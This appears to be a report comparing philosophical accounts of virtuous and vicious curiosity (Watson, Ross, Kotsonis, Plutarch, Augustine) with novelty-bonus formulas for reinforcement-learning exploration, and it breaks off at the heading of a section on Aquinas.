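# Virtuous and vicious curiosity, and whether novelty bonuses can tell important information from trivial

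## Curiosity in people and novelty bonuses in learning agents

Curiosity is the desire to find something out. Psychologists study it as a motive, and philosophers dispute whether and when it is a virtue. Since about 1990, computer scientists have built a rough counterpart into programs that learn by trial and error, giving them an extra reward when they encounter something rare, badly predicted or informative. This reward has several names, including "exploration bonus" and "intrinsic reward". This report uses "novelty bonus" for all of them.

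### State and trait curiosity

Psychologists distinguish state curiosity from trait curiosity. State curiosity is a passing experience, such as wanting to know the answer after hearing a quiz question. Trait curiosity is a lasting disposition to want to know about all sorts of things.

Whatley, Murayama and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity across the adult lifespan*, measured trait and state curiosity in the same 1,218 American adults, aged 20 to 84. To measure trait curiosity, they asked participants to rate ten statements, such as "I enjoy exploring new ideas", from 1 (almost never) to 4 (always). To measure state curiosity, they showed each participant 63 trivia questions chosen at random from a pool of 244 and asked how curious they were to learn each answer, from 1 to 10. The questions were hard enough that people in an earlier study had guessed only about 16% of the answers.

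In *Curiosity across the adult lifespan*, trait and state curiosity were weakly correlated (0.23, where 1 would be a perfect match). Older people had lower trait curiosity (a correlation of −0.18 with age) but higher state curiosity (0.16). These correlations are small, and a single survey cannot separate the effects of growing older from those of having been born earlier. Still, they fit poorly with the idea that a curious person is just someone who has had many curious moments. The link between trait and state curiosity may also be unstable. In one of the two experiments in *Schizotypy and subclinical depression relate to specific trait curiosity dimensions*, state curiosity was associated with several dimensions of trait curiosity, but these associations did not appear in the other.

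One of the trivia questions asked what people add to white sugar to make brown sugar (molasses). A rating of 9 on that question counts as much as a 9 on a question about the causes of a famine would. That is reasonable for measuring how strong a desire is, but it doesn't help in deciding whether the desire is a good one to have.

In *Curiosity was framed*, Whitcomb (2010) argues that curiosity is a desire whose content is always a question, and that only knowledge of the answer satisfies it, much as only nourishment satisfies hunger. On this view, someone who merely feels sure of an answer has not satisfied their curiosity, just as someone who takes a pill that makes them feel full has not eaten. Curious people are those whose character disposes them to have desires of this sort. If Whitcomb is right, every episode of curiosity is about something in particular, and one can ask whether it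 was worth being curious about.

### Why only a trait can be a virtue

Ross (2020), in *The Virtue of Curiosity*, gives the usual tests for a virtue, which go back to Aristotle. A virtue must be lasting, cultivated through effort and choice over a life, and an excellence for which we rightly admire people. A flash of curiosity about brown sugar lasts a few seconds and arises without effort or choice, so it fails at least the first two tests. A standing disposition can pass all three, depending on what kind it is. Ross argues that a virtuously curious person must, among other things, be discerning about which questions to pursue.

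The idea of virtue used here comes from virtue epistemology, an approach to the theory of knowledge that explains the merits of people's beliefs by starting with the qualities of the people who hold them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* traces the contemporary movement to a 1980 paper by Ernest Sosa and divides it into two branches. Virtue reliabilists, including Sosa, count any stable faculty that reliably leads to the truth as an intellectual virtue, such as vision or memory. Virtue responsibilists, such as Linda Zagzebski and Lorraine Code, mean character traits like open-mindedness, fair-mindedness and tenacity. Fair-mindedness plausibly makes someone a better person as well as helping them know things, while good eyesight only helps them know things. Some philosophers think it is pointless to argue over which are the "real" virtues, and the Stanford Encyclopedia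 of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* presents their case that a complete theory needs both faculties and character traits. Curiosity in the sense that Ross defends is a character trait, and from here on "intellectual virtue" means a stable, cultivated and admirable character trait in matters of knowledge and inquiry.

### Reinforcement learning and rare rewards

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to train a program, called an agent. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a real one. At each step the agent is in a state, meaning its current situation (this is unrelated to state curiosity). It takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward, which is a number. The agent's policy is the rule that picks an action for each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward the agent can expect.

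*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) uses a maze that shows how novelty bonuses work and how they go wrong. The maze has nine rooms joined by corridors and is built in VizDoom, a research version of the video game Doom. The state is the current screen frame and the three before it. The agent has four actions: move forward, move left, move right and do nothing. It gets a reward of 1 if it finds a vest in a certain room and 0 otherwise, and the attempt ends after 2,100 steps.

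From the farthest room, the shortest route to the vest takes about 350 steps. An agent that starts out moving at random will hardly ever get there, and until it does, every policy earns zero, so training can't tell which policies are better. Engineers call such rewards sparse. They are common because it is often easy to tell when a task is done but hard to score the steps along the way. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes the same problem in simulated control tasks. In one, a car stuck in a valley earns a reward of 1 when it escapes on the right side. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their controls almost never reached the goal.

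The remedy is to pay the agent for exploring as well as for succeeding:

r = r_ext + β · r_bonus

Here r_ext is the extrinsic reward, given for the task itself, and r_bonus is the novelty bonus. The designer chooses the weight β, which sets how much the bonus counts relative to the extrinsic reward. With β at zero, the agent learns from the extrinsic reward alone. If the designer instead removes the extrinsic reward, the agent explores only for the bonus, which is how Pathak and colleagues trained their agents on Super Mario Bros.

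Engineers usually want an agent that happens on the vest while exploring, or picks up skills that some later task will need, rather than knowledge for its own sake. In *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, a review of the psychology and the engineering, Baldassarre (2019) argues that extrinsic motives such as hunger bring their benefit more or less when they operate, while intrinsic ones bring it later, when the animal or robot uses what it has learned. He therefore suggests testing a curious robot in two phases, first letting it play without any goal, then setting it tasks to see whether the play helped. The test is sensible, but its results come too late to affect the bonus the robot receives while playing.

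### Three ways to compute the bonus

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has been somewhere before:

r_bonus = 1 / √N(s, a)

N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, so the weighted bonus is β divided by the square root of that number. The bonus for a corridor is β on the first visit, half that on the fourth and a tenth of it on the hundredth. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a version of this rule from Strehl and Littman (2008). The rule uses a square root because statistical uncertainty shrinks at that rate, which is why a pollster has to ask four times as many people to halve the margin of error. In small environments, the rule has a mathematical guarantee on how far the agent can fall short of the best policy.

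Large environments break it, because the agent almost never sees exactly the same thing twice. Houthooft and colleagues point to a simulated walker whose states and actions take 26 numbers to describe. Sort each number into just ten bins, and the table of counts needs 10²⁶ entries. Bellemare and colleagues got around this with what they call a pseudo-count. A statistical model assigns a probability ρ to the current screen, sees it once more, and then assigns a new probability ρ′. The pseudo-count is

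N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose the model gives the screen a probability of 1 in 100 before the update and 2 in 101 after. The formula then gives exactly 1, as if the agent had seen that screen once in a hundred screens. If the probability barely changes, the model had already learned screens like this one, so the pseudo-count is high and the bonus low. An agent with this kind of bonus played Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where rewards are so rare that most published agents averaged close to zero. Within 50 million frames, it learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level.

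A second family of bonuses uses prediction error. The agent forecasts what its action will lead to and gets paid for being wrong:

r_bonus = ½ ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

In this formula, s′ is the next state, φ(s′) is a summary of it as a list of numbers, and φ̂(s′) is the agent's forecast of that list. The bonus is half the squared distance between the two lists. An agent that enters an unfamiliar room will forecast badly and receive a large bonus, but by the twentieth visit it will forecast well and receive almost none. The main innovation in the version by Pathak and colleagues was φ. They trained a neural network to work out which action the agent had taken between two successive views, and used that network's internal summary as φ. This training does not push the network to keep details unrelated to the agent's actions. Without a filter like this, a television showing static would keep producing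 a bonus indefinitely, since static is unpredictable. With the bonus as its only reward, their agent crossed a good part of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

The last of the three is information gain, the amount by which the agent can expect an observation to reduce its uncertainty:

r_bonus = H(Θ | h, a) − H(Θ | h, a, S′)

Θ stands for how the environment works, which the agent does not fully know; h is everything the agent has seen so far, and S′ is the next state, averaged over the possibilities. H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, often given in bits. If the agent gives equal probability to a lever opening the left door or the right one, its uncertainty is one bit, so pulling the lever gains it one bit and pulling it again gains nothing. Computing this exactly is usually infeasible for a neural network. Houthooft and colleagues used a network that keeps a range of plausible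 values for each of its weights, and rewarded the agent according to how far each observation shifted those ranges.

Bellemare and colleagues linked counting to information gain by proving that, for a broad class of models, the information gain from a state is at most one divided by its pseudo-count. By this measure, an agent has little left to learn from something it has seen many times.

### Where the bonuses come from

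Psychologists had the idea first. Baldassarre traces it to mid-century experiments in which animals worked at puzzles spontaneously, which was hard to explain with theories based on drives like hunger. He credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first computational version, in 1991. Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) starts a year earlier, with a system rewarded in proportion to its prediction errors. By 1991 he had recognised the problem with noise and was rewarding improvement in the predictor instead. A 1995 version measured how far an observation changed the system's beliefs.

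Novelty bonuses stayed at the margins for a long time, and in 2016 Bellemare and colleagues suspected that thin theoretical foundations were the reason. Their paper and VIME, both from 2016, and a 2017 paper by Pathak and colleagues combined these bonuses with deep neural networks, and others soon built on them. The *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) trained agents on prediction error alone across Atari games, 3D mazes and simulated robots. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) covers a later variant that computes pseudo-counts over features of the screen. The *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) still includes VIME, with a warning that its network needs a lot of computation.

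### What the formulas leave out

None of these bonuses measures how important the information is. N is the number of visits, whatever the agent was visiting. Prediction error is a distance between two lists of numbers. Entropy depends only on probabilities, so one bit about which door a lever opens counts as much as one bit about whether a drug is poisonous. The filter that Pathak and colleagues built comes closest to an exception, but it selects for what the agent's actions can affect, and plenty of trivial things are easy to affect. The extrinsic reward does record something the designer cares about, but the total reward only adds it to the bonus, which is the same size whether or not the new information bears on the task.

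People who admire curiosity seem to care about its subject. Ross thinks an obsession with football transfers does no credit to anyone's intellect, but finds the same appetite for a fundamental question in science admirable. Whitcomb uses the word "significance" for whatever makes one true belief intellectually better than another. A good inquirer's curiosity depends on what the information is about, and these novelty-bonus formulas have no term for that. This difference exists whether or not a maze-running program can have a good or bad character. The question is whether such a bonus can still separate important information from trivial information and, if it can't, what a designer would have to add.

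## Virtuous curiosity as concern for worthwhile questions

Watson (2022), in *The Role of Curiosity in Successful Collaboration*, includes the worth of what a person wants to know in her definition of virtuous curiosity. She defines virtuously curious people as characteristically motivated to acquire worthwhile epistemic goods (information, knowledge, understanding and the like) that they lack or believe they lack.

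### Watson's three conditions

Watson calls the motivation characteristic because it is a lasting part of the person's character. It is also intrinsic, meaning that the person wants to learn the thing for its own sake. The ignorance condition depends on what people believe they know, so someone who thinks they know why the sky is blue won't be curious about it, even if their explanation is wrong. The worthwhileness condition requires the thing to be valuable, relevant or significant in some sense. It is the most important of the three conditions and also the vaguest.

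If virtuous curiosity didn't require worthwhile questions, the virtue would be easy to acquire. A man who writes down the number plate of every car that passes his house may have done this for thirty years, unpaid, and he never knows the next number in advance. He has the motivation and the ignorance. If he lacks anything, it is a worthwhile object. Bortolotti and Murphy-Hollies (2023), in *Why We Should Be Curious about Each Other*, also treat curiosity as a disposition to attain information that is both new and worthwhile.

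Watson (2018), in *Educating for Good Questioning*, explains more fully what "worthwhile" means. Good questioners, she writes, avoid trivial information and seek what is relevant or significant given their aims and context. At a crime scene, it would be poor judgement to ask the detective what she had for lunch instead of whether she has checked for fingerprints, or to ask her three-year-old daughter about the fingerprints. Watson assumes that lunch has no bearing on the investigation. The lunch question isn't trivial in itself, and would be worth asking if someone had poisoned the detective.

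Good questioning in this sense is a skill, and Watson separates skills from virtues in two ways. A pianist who gives up playing still has the skill, while a man who stops telling the truth is no longer honest. And a pianist who plays only for money is no less skilled for it, while a man who tells the truth only for money isn't virtuously honest. So someone can be very good at asking questions that hurt or embarrass people, but still lack the virtue, which requires the right motivation as well as the skill.

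In *Social Inquisitiveness*, Cabral (2024) breaks Watson's account of the virtuous questioner into four norms that one could check separately. The questioner must sincerely want to know more, aim at worthwhile information, choose the right time, place and source, and ask the question clearly.

### Why more curiosity isn't always better

Ross argues that the virtue of curiosity can't just be a disposition to be curious often and to act on it, even though we call people angry if they often get angry. Having an experience takes no ability, whereas a virtue consists in regulating one's feelings and conduct to suit the situation. Ross also follows Aristotle in placing each virtue between two vices. Conscientiousness, for example, lies between carelessness and fussiness, and nobody can have too much of it, because the excess would be fussiness. But a person can be curious too often, or about the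 wrong things, so Ross looks at the ways curiosity goes wrong to find what the virtue needs.

Virtuous curiosity needs to be discerning, which Ross illustrates by contrasting football transfers with fundamental science. A person can fail by caring too much about trivia or by having no curiosity at all about nature, history, philosophy or the arts, although Ross doesn't expect anyone to care about every important subject. Choosing a respectable subject isn't enough, because a person can still ask poor questions about it. Ross describes a student who is preoccupied with the dates of great historical events and never asks about their causes.

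Curiosity also needs to be exacting. Suppose a student wonders why the Weimar Republic, Germany's government after the First World War, suffered hyperinflation, and a reliable source answers that it adopted imprudent economic policies. That is true but explains almost nothing about what was distinctive in the episode. Students who routinely stop there will do well in quizzes but understand very little. The opposite failing is to inquire for too long, either by pursuing causal details too small to explain anything or by persisting despite overwhelming evidence that the thing is impossible. Ross's example is someone consumed for years by whether they can build a perpetual motion machine. He notes that some patent offices receive so many applications for these machines that they have special rules to discourage them.

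Finally, curiosity needs to be timely. Good questions can interrupt serious work, just as gossip and football scores can. An academic whose curiosity about new ideas keeps her from ever finishing a rigorous project has a fault, even if each new idea deserves attention. Ross leaves open whether curiosity that damages a friendship is an intellectual failing or only a moral one.

Ross suggests that these requirements are connected because some inquiries are more fertile than others. People have limited time and ability, and the virtuous person uses them where they will lead to more knowledge or understanding. But it is hard to measure how much someone has learned. Someone may learn a vast number of true propositions about football transfers and still, on any natural view, have learned less than they would have by studying chemistry for the same time. Ross admits that he has no account of how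 to measure knowledge that gives this result, and says epistemologists have largely neglected the problem. This gap is serious because if counting new truths gives the wrong answer for people, counting new states or bits may well give the wrong answer for a program.

### The motive behind the question

Virtue responsibilists put great weight on motivation. Zagzebski's *Virtues of the Mind* (1996) is the classic statement. Watson reports that, for Zagzebski, every intellectual virtue has a motivation component and a skill or success component. Ross quotes her description of the motivation as "the motivation for knowledge", where knowledge stands for epistemic goods in general. Jason Baehr's *The Inquiring Mind* (2011) lists curiosity under "initial motivation", the kind that gets an inquiry going, and describes the virtues as growing out of something like a love of epistemic goods. Kotsonis's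 *A novel understanding of the nature of epistemic vice* (2022) quotes Baehr as saying that vice simply involves a lack of desire for knowledge.

Not everyone in this tradition thinks a single motivation unites the virtues, and those who think so disagree about what may lie behind it. Thomas Hobbes thought that the desire for knowledge was at bottom a desire for power. Zagzebski holds that if he was right, the same traits would still be virtues. Ross disagrees, and uses an invented scientist called Clement to explain why.

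Clement reliably becomes curious about the latest scientific controversies and investigates them to find the truth. He has cultivated this habit for years because he wants recognition, influence and victory over his rivals. When a rival explains a puzzling phenomenon, Clement feels bitter regret and takes no pleasure in knowing the answer. His curiosity is discerning, exacting and timely, but it seems wrong to admire his intellectual character for it. Ross compares him to someone who gives money to anti-smoking causes only because cigar smoke reminds them of a relative they can't stand. The donation does good, but the donor doesn't appreciate what is bad about the tobacco industry.

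You can want an answer without being curious. If your boss asks how many reams of paper are in the cupboard, you may want to find out only because you were asked. One might therefore object that Clement isn't curious and only wants answers. But Ross points out that curiosity can grow out of almost any long-standing concern. A Bond villain who wakes up desperate to know whether 007 has fallen into the trap is surely curious, though his curiosity comes from wanting to rule the world.

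Ross adds that virtuous curiosity must rest on appreciating epistemic goods for their own sake. People can do this without having a theory of the value of knowledge. In his example, Hamish is on a hiking holiday and starts wondering what causes earthquakes and whether Ben Nevis is growing or shrinking. Asked why he cares, Hamish might say that he likes to learn about nature or enjoys knowing why things are the way they are. Either answer is enough, because these are roughly the reasons geology is worth asking about. A geologist who wants to understand rocks only to get a job with an oil company doesn't qualify. Most people have mixed motives, and Ross counts them as virtuous to the extent that this appreciation moves them.

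The requirement fits awkwardly with Watson's opening example, the Oxford/AstraZeneca team, who had an urgent practical motive for their work on a COVID-19 vaccine. On Ross's account, a researcher who wanted to understand the immune response only to save lives would lack the virtue of curiosity. Ross could answer that she has a different and better virtue. But then lacking curiosity seems to matter little, and the case against Clement may rest more on his goal being ugly than on his having a goal.

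There is also a practical argument for intrinsic motivation. Watson cites work in educational psychology that links it to persistence and better learning. She also cites an effect, first identified in 1973, in which offering people a reward for something they already enjoyed seemed to weaken their interest in it. Members of a research team who work only for promotion may stop once they get it, or once they know they won't. Watson concedes that the effects of rewards are complicated. Most of the evidence comes from classrooms, so applying it to research teams is her inference. Still, the argument suggests a usable test for Clement. If he would drop a question as soon as it went out of fashion, he cared about something other than the question.

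### Whether curiosity has to succeed

Zagzebski thinks a virtue must be reliably successful in reaching its end, while Baehr disagrees. Ross sides with Baehr on curiosity and gives three arguments. First, we judge people's curiosity before they have inquired into anything, so our judgement can't depend on their success. Second, curiosity only starts an inquiry, and whether the inquiry goes well depends on other virtues such as conscientiousness and tenacity. Third, some of the most admirable curiosity is aimed at questions so hard that the inquirer will probably fail. Ptolemy was wrong about the cosmos, but it still seems right to praise him for being curious about it.

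The argument from early judgement is weaker than it looks, because someone who thinks reliability matters can reply that early judgements are predictions based on what that kind of curiosity usually achieves. The case of Ptolemy is harder to answer, though Ross says that none of the arguments is a knock-down objection. Watson's position on inquisitiveness, as Cabral presents it, is a sensible compromise. It requires that the questioning be likely to improve the questioner's knowledge if correct answers are available. This condition allows Ptolemy to count as virtuous while excluding people whose questions would teach them nothing even if answered. It also lets us assess an inquirer's choice of question before any answer arrives.

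### Elitism and harmless hobbies

This account of virtuous curiosity depends on some questions being more worthwhile than others, and the obvious objection is that professors will favor academic subjects. Ross accepts a "mild epistemic elitism". He thinks we typically value an intellectual life full of wonder about art and science above one preoccupied with sports and gossip. His appeal to what "we" value is thin evidence, since another group might disagree.

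His remark about fertility makes a better defence. Hamish's geology is worth pursuing because it yields explanations and new ways of sorting and investigating things. This standard ranks questions by what their answers lead to, whatever the subject, so it does not favour universities. A football fan who asks why home teams win more often, or how clubs set a price for a player, meets it better than the history student with his list of dates.

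Virtuous curiosity is compatible with having hobbies. The virtue is a disposition, so Ross asks only that a person's curiosity be oriented towards good objects overall, and he says it isn't vicious to be curious about sports now and then. He describes his own curiosity about the Blues' score on a Saturday afternoon as neither virtuous nor vicious, and the same is true of most hobbies. The man with the number plates may be happy and harm nobody, and the accounts imply only that his hobby isn't a reason to admire his mind.

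Another reply to the charge of elitism uses Watson's phrase about the questioner's aims and context. Player transfers are then worthwhile to a football agent, and nobody needs to rank football against physics. But almost anything becomes worthwhile given some aim. A blackmailer, for example, has a good reason to want his neighbours' letters. Watson's later wording, "in some sense", leaves open whether worth depends on the inquirer's aims or on the question itself, and philosophers who try to say what makes a question significant disagree about much the same issue.

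### The excellent gossiper

Kotsonis describes an excellent gossiper called Nick. Nick gossips with Andreas, a former partner of his boss Stephan, and learns the truth about Stephan's love affairs, wealth and panic attacks. He wants to know these things for their own sake, and he could hardly have learned them any other way. He is strongly motivated and usually succeeds, so he seems to have what responsibilists require of an intellectually virtuous person. But he has learned private facts about Stephan without Stephan's consent.

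Kotsonis groups Nick with two others. John opens his neighbours' mail out of sheer thirst for information, then delivers it as if unread. Gale questions her best friend Harry over dinner about his health and his bad relationship with his sister, in front of Harry's new partner, who knew nothing about either. Kotsonis thinks all three have intellectual vices, and that the leading theories can't explain why. Motivationalists, such as Zagzebski and Baehr, trace intellectual vice to a weak or bad desire for knowledge, but these three have plenty of desire for it. Quassim Cassam defines intellectual vices as traits that systematically get in the way of gaining, keeping or sharing knowledge, but John ends up knowing more, and his neighbours still get their letters.

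He proposes widening both theories. Vices would include traits that cause other kinds of epistemic harm as well as those that block knowledge, and defective motives would include an excessive desire to know as well as a weak one.

An obvious objection is that John's fault is moral, not intellectual. Kotsonis replies that responsibilists draw no sharp line between moral and intellectual virtues. He also argues that the harm is epistemic in its own right, and that it happens as soon as John reads the letter, whether or not he uses the contents, because his neighbours lose their choice about who knows their affairs. Calling this harm epistemic is a stretch. Kotsonis builds on Miranda Fricker's work on epistemic injustice, the wrong of failing to take someone seriously as a source of knowledge, for instance by disbelieving them out of prejudice. John doesn't disbelieve his neighbours but wrongs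 them as people he knows things about, which may be a different kind of wrong.

The worthwhileness condition may not rule out Nick's curiosity, whatever label we give it. Ross would say that Nick isn't discerning, since gossip is one of Ross's standard examples of a trivial object. But Stephan's panic attacks aren't trivial, especially to Stephan. Kotsonis gives a clearer case, in which a scientist with an overwhelming urge to learn the truth secretly reads her colleagues' results and, as a consequence, makes an epochal breakthrough in understanding the universe. Her question is as worthwhile as any, yet Kotsonis still counts her snooping as a display of vice, even if its benefits outweigh the harm in this instance.

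So a person can want to know something worthwhile, for the right reasons, and still be wrong to find it out. *The morality of gossip* similarly argues that some gossip is wrong because it fails to treat people with the concern and respect owed to them, rather than because it is trivial. A defender of the virtue accounts could accept that a virtuously curious person sometimes wrongs others. But it seems better to add a separate condition, close to what Neil Manson calls epistemic restraint, and use worthwhileness only to rule out trivial questions.

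### The case for curiosity that ignores our interests

The most direct challenge to worthwhileness comes from philosophers who think curiosity is valuable largely because it can arise before we know whether a subject matters to us. Schmitt and Lahroodi (2008), in *The Epistemic Value of Curiosity*, treat curiosity as an appetite. Something catches our attention, a desire to know about it arises, and the desire keeps our attention there. They call this desire "motivationally original", meaning that it doesn't derive from a desire we already had.

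They find three sources of value in curiosity. It is tenacious, so wanting to know whether one thing is true leads us to related matters and deepens our knowledge. It is somewhat biased towards subjects in which we already have a practical or intellectual interest. Most important, in their view, it is largely independent of our interests, so it fixes our attention on things we had no reason to care about and broadens what we know.

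This is a strong argument, because people's sense of what is worth asking depends on what they already know. Someone who has never heard of plate tectonics can't rank questions about it. If they pursued only the questions that looked worthwhile to them, they would keep returning to subjects they already understood well enough to value, and would never discover their mistakes about what matters. Curiosity that any odd rock can arouse doesn't have this problem. Teaching seems to support this. Schmitt and Lahroodi point out that teachers use puzzles, striking demonstrations and unexpected connections to excite curiosity, which would be pointless if pupils could be curious only about what already interested them.

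Comparing curiosity to an appetite also suggests that its object doesn't have to justify it. Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, describes the view that curiosity resembles thirst, so satisfying it seems good in itself. If so, learning what people add to white sugar to make brown sugar is good for anyone who wonders about it.

Someone who holds that virtuous curiosity must concern worthwhile questions can grant that curiosity is useful for inquiry and knowledge, which is what Schmitt and Lahroodi set out to explain. Watson and Ross ask a different question, which is when curiosity is an excellence. An appetite can be very useful on the whole even if acting on it is not always to a person's credit. For example, it is good to drink when thirsty, but nobody admires a person's character for doing so.

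The defender can also reply that a question may be worthwhile even if it has no connection to our interests. Plate tectonics was significant before the beginner had heard of it. Ross requires that people be sensitive to significance, and Hamish meets this requirement by liking to know how nature works, with no prior interest in geology and no calculation of what he will gain. But this reply works only if worth belongs to the question itself. If "worthwhile" means relevant to the inquirer's present aims, the condition rules out exactly the curiosity that Schmitt and Lahroodi describe. That reading best avoids elitism, but it accounts least well for curiosity's breadth.

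Wide knowledge is worth having because some of it turns out to matter. If nearly everything that could catch your attention were as trivial as the next number plate, wandering attention would broaden your knowledge but do you little good. This is easy to miss in the classroom, where the teacher has already chosen a subject worth learning and uses the puzzle only to get pupils to look at it. There is less reason to trust curiosity in a setting that nobody has chosen so carefully. Watson (2022), in *Cultivating Curiosity in the Information Age*, worries about what happens to unchecked curiosity among people who rely on new technologies, and recommends training a restricted form of it through good questioning.

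These replies don't fully refute Schmitt and Lahroodi. An inquirer who never looked at anything without first seeing its importance would miss a great deal, and Ross needs some such explanation for allowing occasional idle curiosity. A reasonable compromise lets almost anything start curiosity but requires discernment about how long to pursue it. How much undirected looking this permits is unclear, and presumably depends on how much time and effort looking takes and how often it leads to something worthwhile.

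### What a virtuous inquirer does

Together, these accounts and the objections to them yield the seven conditions below. The conditions describe conduct, so a reader can apply them to an inquirer without first deciding whether it has a character. Success isn't one of them, for the reasons that Ptolemy's case illustrates.

1. The inquirer pursues a question when it lacks the answer, or has reason to think so, and stops once it has an adequate one.
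2. Given two questions that are equally open and equally hard to answer, it prefers the more worthwhile, and it keeps doing so when the less worthwhile one is newer or more surprising.
3. It goes past a true but shallow answer when a fuller one is within reach, and it gives up when the remaining details explain nothing or the question has proved hopeless.
4. It puts a question off when pursuing it would interrupt a better inquiry.
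5. It keeps pursuing worthwhile questions when reward or recognition for doing so is taken away.
6. It gives some attention to things unconnected with its current goals, and drops them if they lead nowhere.
7. It leaves alone information that it would wrong someone to collect, however interesting or important that information is.

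## Idle and prying curiosity in Plutarch, Augustine and Aquinas

Earlier Europeans would have recognized Kotsonis's excellent gossiper as vicious. According to Harrison's *Curiosity, Forbidden Knowledge, and the Reformation of Natural Philosophy*, Europeans regarded curiosity as an intellectual vice from the time of the early Church Fathers to the start of the seventeenth century. They thought that curious people were proud and looked into things that were forbidden, useless, unknowable or likely to start quarrels. This vice, called *curiositas* in Latin, was narrower than the desire to know, which Aquinas, for one, thought natural. The writers who condemned it had particular faults in mind, but these varied from writer to writer.

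### Plutarch's busybody

The Greek essayist Plutarch, writing around AD 100, called the vice *polypragmosyne*, which is closer to "meddlesomeness" than to "curiosity". The Roman author Aulus Gellius already found the word hard to translate. Plutarch's *De curiositate* defines it as "a desire to learn the troubles of others" (in William Helmbold's 1939 translation). The busybody wants to know whose grandfather was a Syrian, who has fallen behind with the interest on a loan, and what two people were whispering about in the corner. He asks people to skip the details of a wedding but listens eagerly to an account of adultery.

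Plutarch argues that prying curiosity is malicious. He reasons that it is a passion for whatever is hidden, that nobody hides a good thing, and that the busybody must therefore be looking for bad things, and he counts enjoying other people's misfortune as malice. But people do hide good things, such as savings from thieves and unfinished poems from friends. So someone can love secrets without wishing anyone ill, as John, the mail-opener in Kotsonis's example, seems to.

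Plutarch's better argument against prying applies even when the motive is good. He imagines a famous physician going from house to house, asking whether a man has an abscess or a woman has cancer of the womb. His questions might save lives, but people would drive him away because they hadn't sent for him. He means well, so the only thing wrong with his visit is that nobody invited him. Busybodies ask about the same things, but to expose them rather than cure them. Plutarch also quotes the philosopher Xenocrates, who held that looking into another person's house is no different from setting foot in it.

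The busybody also craves news. He wants to hear of calamities while they are "hot and fresh", hurries to the market and the harbour to ask for the latest, and is annoyed when there isn't any. Plutarch asks whether he thinks the city has changed its constitution in three hours. He praises the magistrates of Locri, who fined anyone who came home from a trip and asked for news. He recommends telling a friend who offers something new that you would prefer something useful.

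Plutarch's most disturbing example is a market in Rome, where some visitors ignored the paintings and statues and went to look at people with no calves, very short arms or three eyes. These people were slaves, as Neil Manson explains in *Epistemic restraint and the vice of curiosity* (2012). Buyers kept many of them as curiosities or pets, and deformed slaves sold for so much that people deliberately disabled some children. Plutarch uses the market only to make a point about the visitors, who he says would soon feel sick if they were taken there again and again. He thinks the busybody should likewise look back over his store of other people's failings and ask what good it has done him. This misses the worst thing about the market, which is that the visitors' curiosity helped make the cruelty profitable.

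Plutarch adds that the vice defeats itself. People stop talking when the busybody arrives, as they would put away food when a cat runs by, so he is often the only person who hasn't heard what everyone else is allowed to know.

Plutarch thinks people acquire the vice by habit and can lose it the same way, so he sets exercises. The easiest is not to read the inscriptions on tombs and walls while travelling. Reading them does no harm in itself, but it trains people to look for things that don't concern them. For the same reason, hunters don't let young hounds follow every scent. He then advises people not to look through other people's doors, to stay seated when a crowd runs to see something, and to walk past a theatre where a successful show is playing. He also recommends leaving a letter unopened for a while. A senator named Rusticus once received a letter from the emperor during one of Plutarch's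 lectures in Rome. Plutarch paused so that he could read it, but Rusticus left the seal unbroken until the audience had gone. The hardest exercise is to refuse, sometimes, to hear things that do concern you.

Plutarch also suggests substitutes. A curious person can ask where the moon's light goes when it wanes, or why some plants are evergreen, without intruding on anyone. If he wants poisonings and seductions, he can read about them in history without hurting anyone he knows. This advice is hard to reconcile with Plutarch's later warning that indulging curiosity about permitted things strengthens it until people pursue forbidden ones. Whether a substitute weakens or strengthens a habit is an empirical question, and Plutarch offers only anecdotes. The example of Oedipus weakens his case. Plutarch blames curiosity for Oedipus's ruin, but Oedipus wanted to know who he was, which is much closer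 to the self-examination Plutarch recommends than to spying on the neighbours.

### Augustine on knowing only in order to know

Augustine, a bishop in Roman North Africa, wrote *The Confessions of St. Augustin* around 400. In the tenth book he goes through the temptations he still feels. One is a vain longing disguised as knowledge and learning. He calls it "the lust of the eyes", a phrase from the First Letter of John. He applies the phrase to all the senses because people use words for sight whenever they want to find something out, as when they say "see how it sounds".

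Augustine separates curiosity from the love of pleasure by what people seek. People who want pleasure look for things that are beautiful, melodious or soft, while curious people also seek out the opposite, just to have the experience. Nobody enjoys the sight of a mangled corpse, but if there is one nearby, people flock to it and turn pale. This is good evidence for Schmitt and Lahroodi's later claim that curiosity doesn't derive from other desires.

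Augustine blames this longing for things as varied as strange shows at the theatre, magic, and asking God for miracles merely to test him. He also blames it for research into the hidden powers of nature, which he thinks does people no good and in which they "desire nothing but to know". Ross takes almost the opposite view, admiring Hamish, the hiker who wonders about Ben Nevis, because he wants to understand the mountain for its own sake, which is the motive Augustine condemns.

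Part of the reason, according to an editor's note to the passage, is that Augustine ultimately wanted to know only God and the soul, and valued the laws of nature only as far as they led to God. At the time of his conversion he argued that the liberal sciences lead to divine wisdom. He later regretted this, pointing out that many holy people lack such learning and many who have it aren't holy.

The chapter's best examples are trivial ones. Augustine no longer goes to the circus to watch a dog chase a hare, but if he rides past a chase in the fields, it may distract him from a serious thought, even though he doesn't turn aside to follow it. At home he stops to watch a lizard catching flies or a spider winding them in its web. He goes on to praise the creator of these animals, but he admits that he didn't start watching for that reason, and that getting up quickly is not the same as not falling.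 Such idle thoughts then interrupt his prayers.

Augustine's complaint that the lizard interrupted him is easy to accept. His complaint that he looked at it for the wrong reason is harder to accept, because looking at it led him to praise God, which he considers the best thought a person can have. If he had trained himself never to glance at the lizard, he would have lost that praise too. His strictness makes sense for someone who thinks he owes God his full attention all the time, but anyone who judges an inquiry by where it leads will think this one went well.

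### Aquinas on studiousness and curiosity

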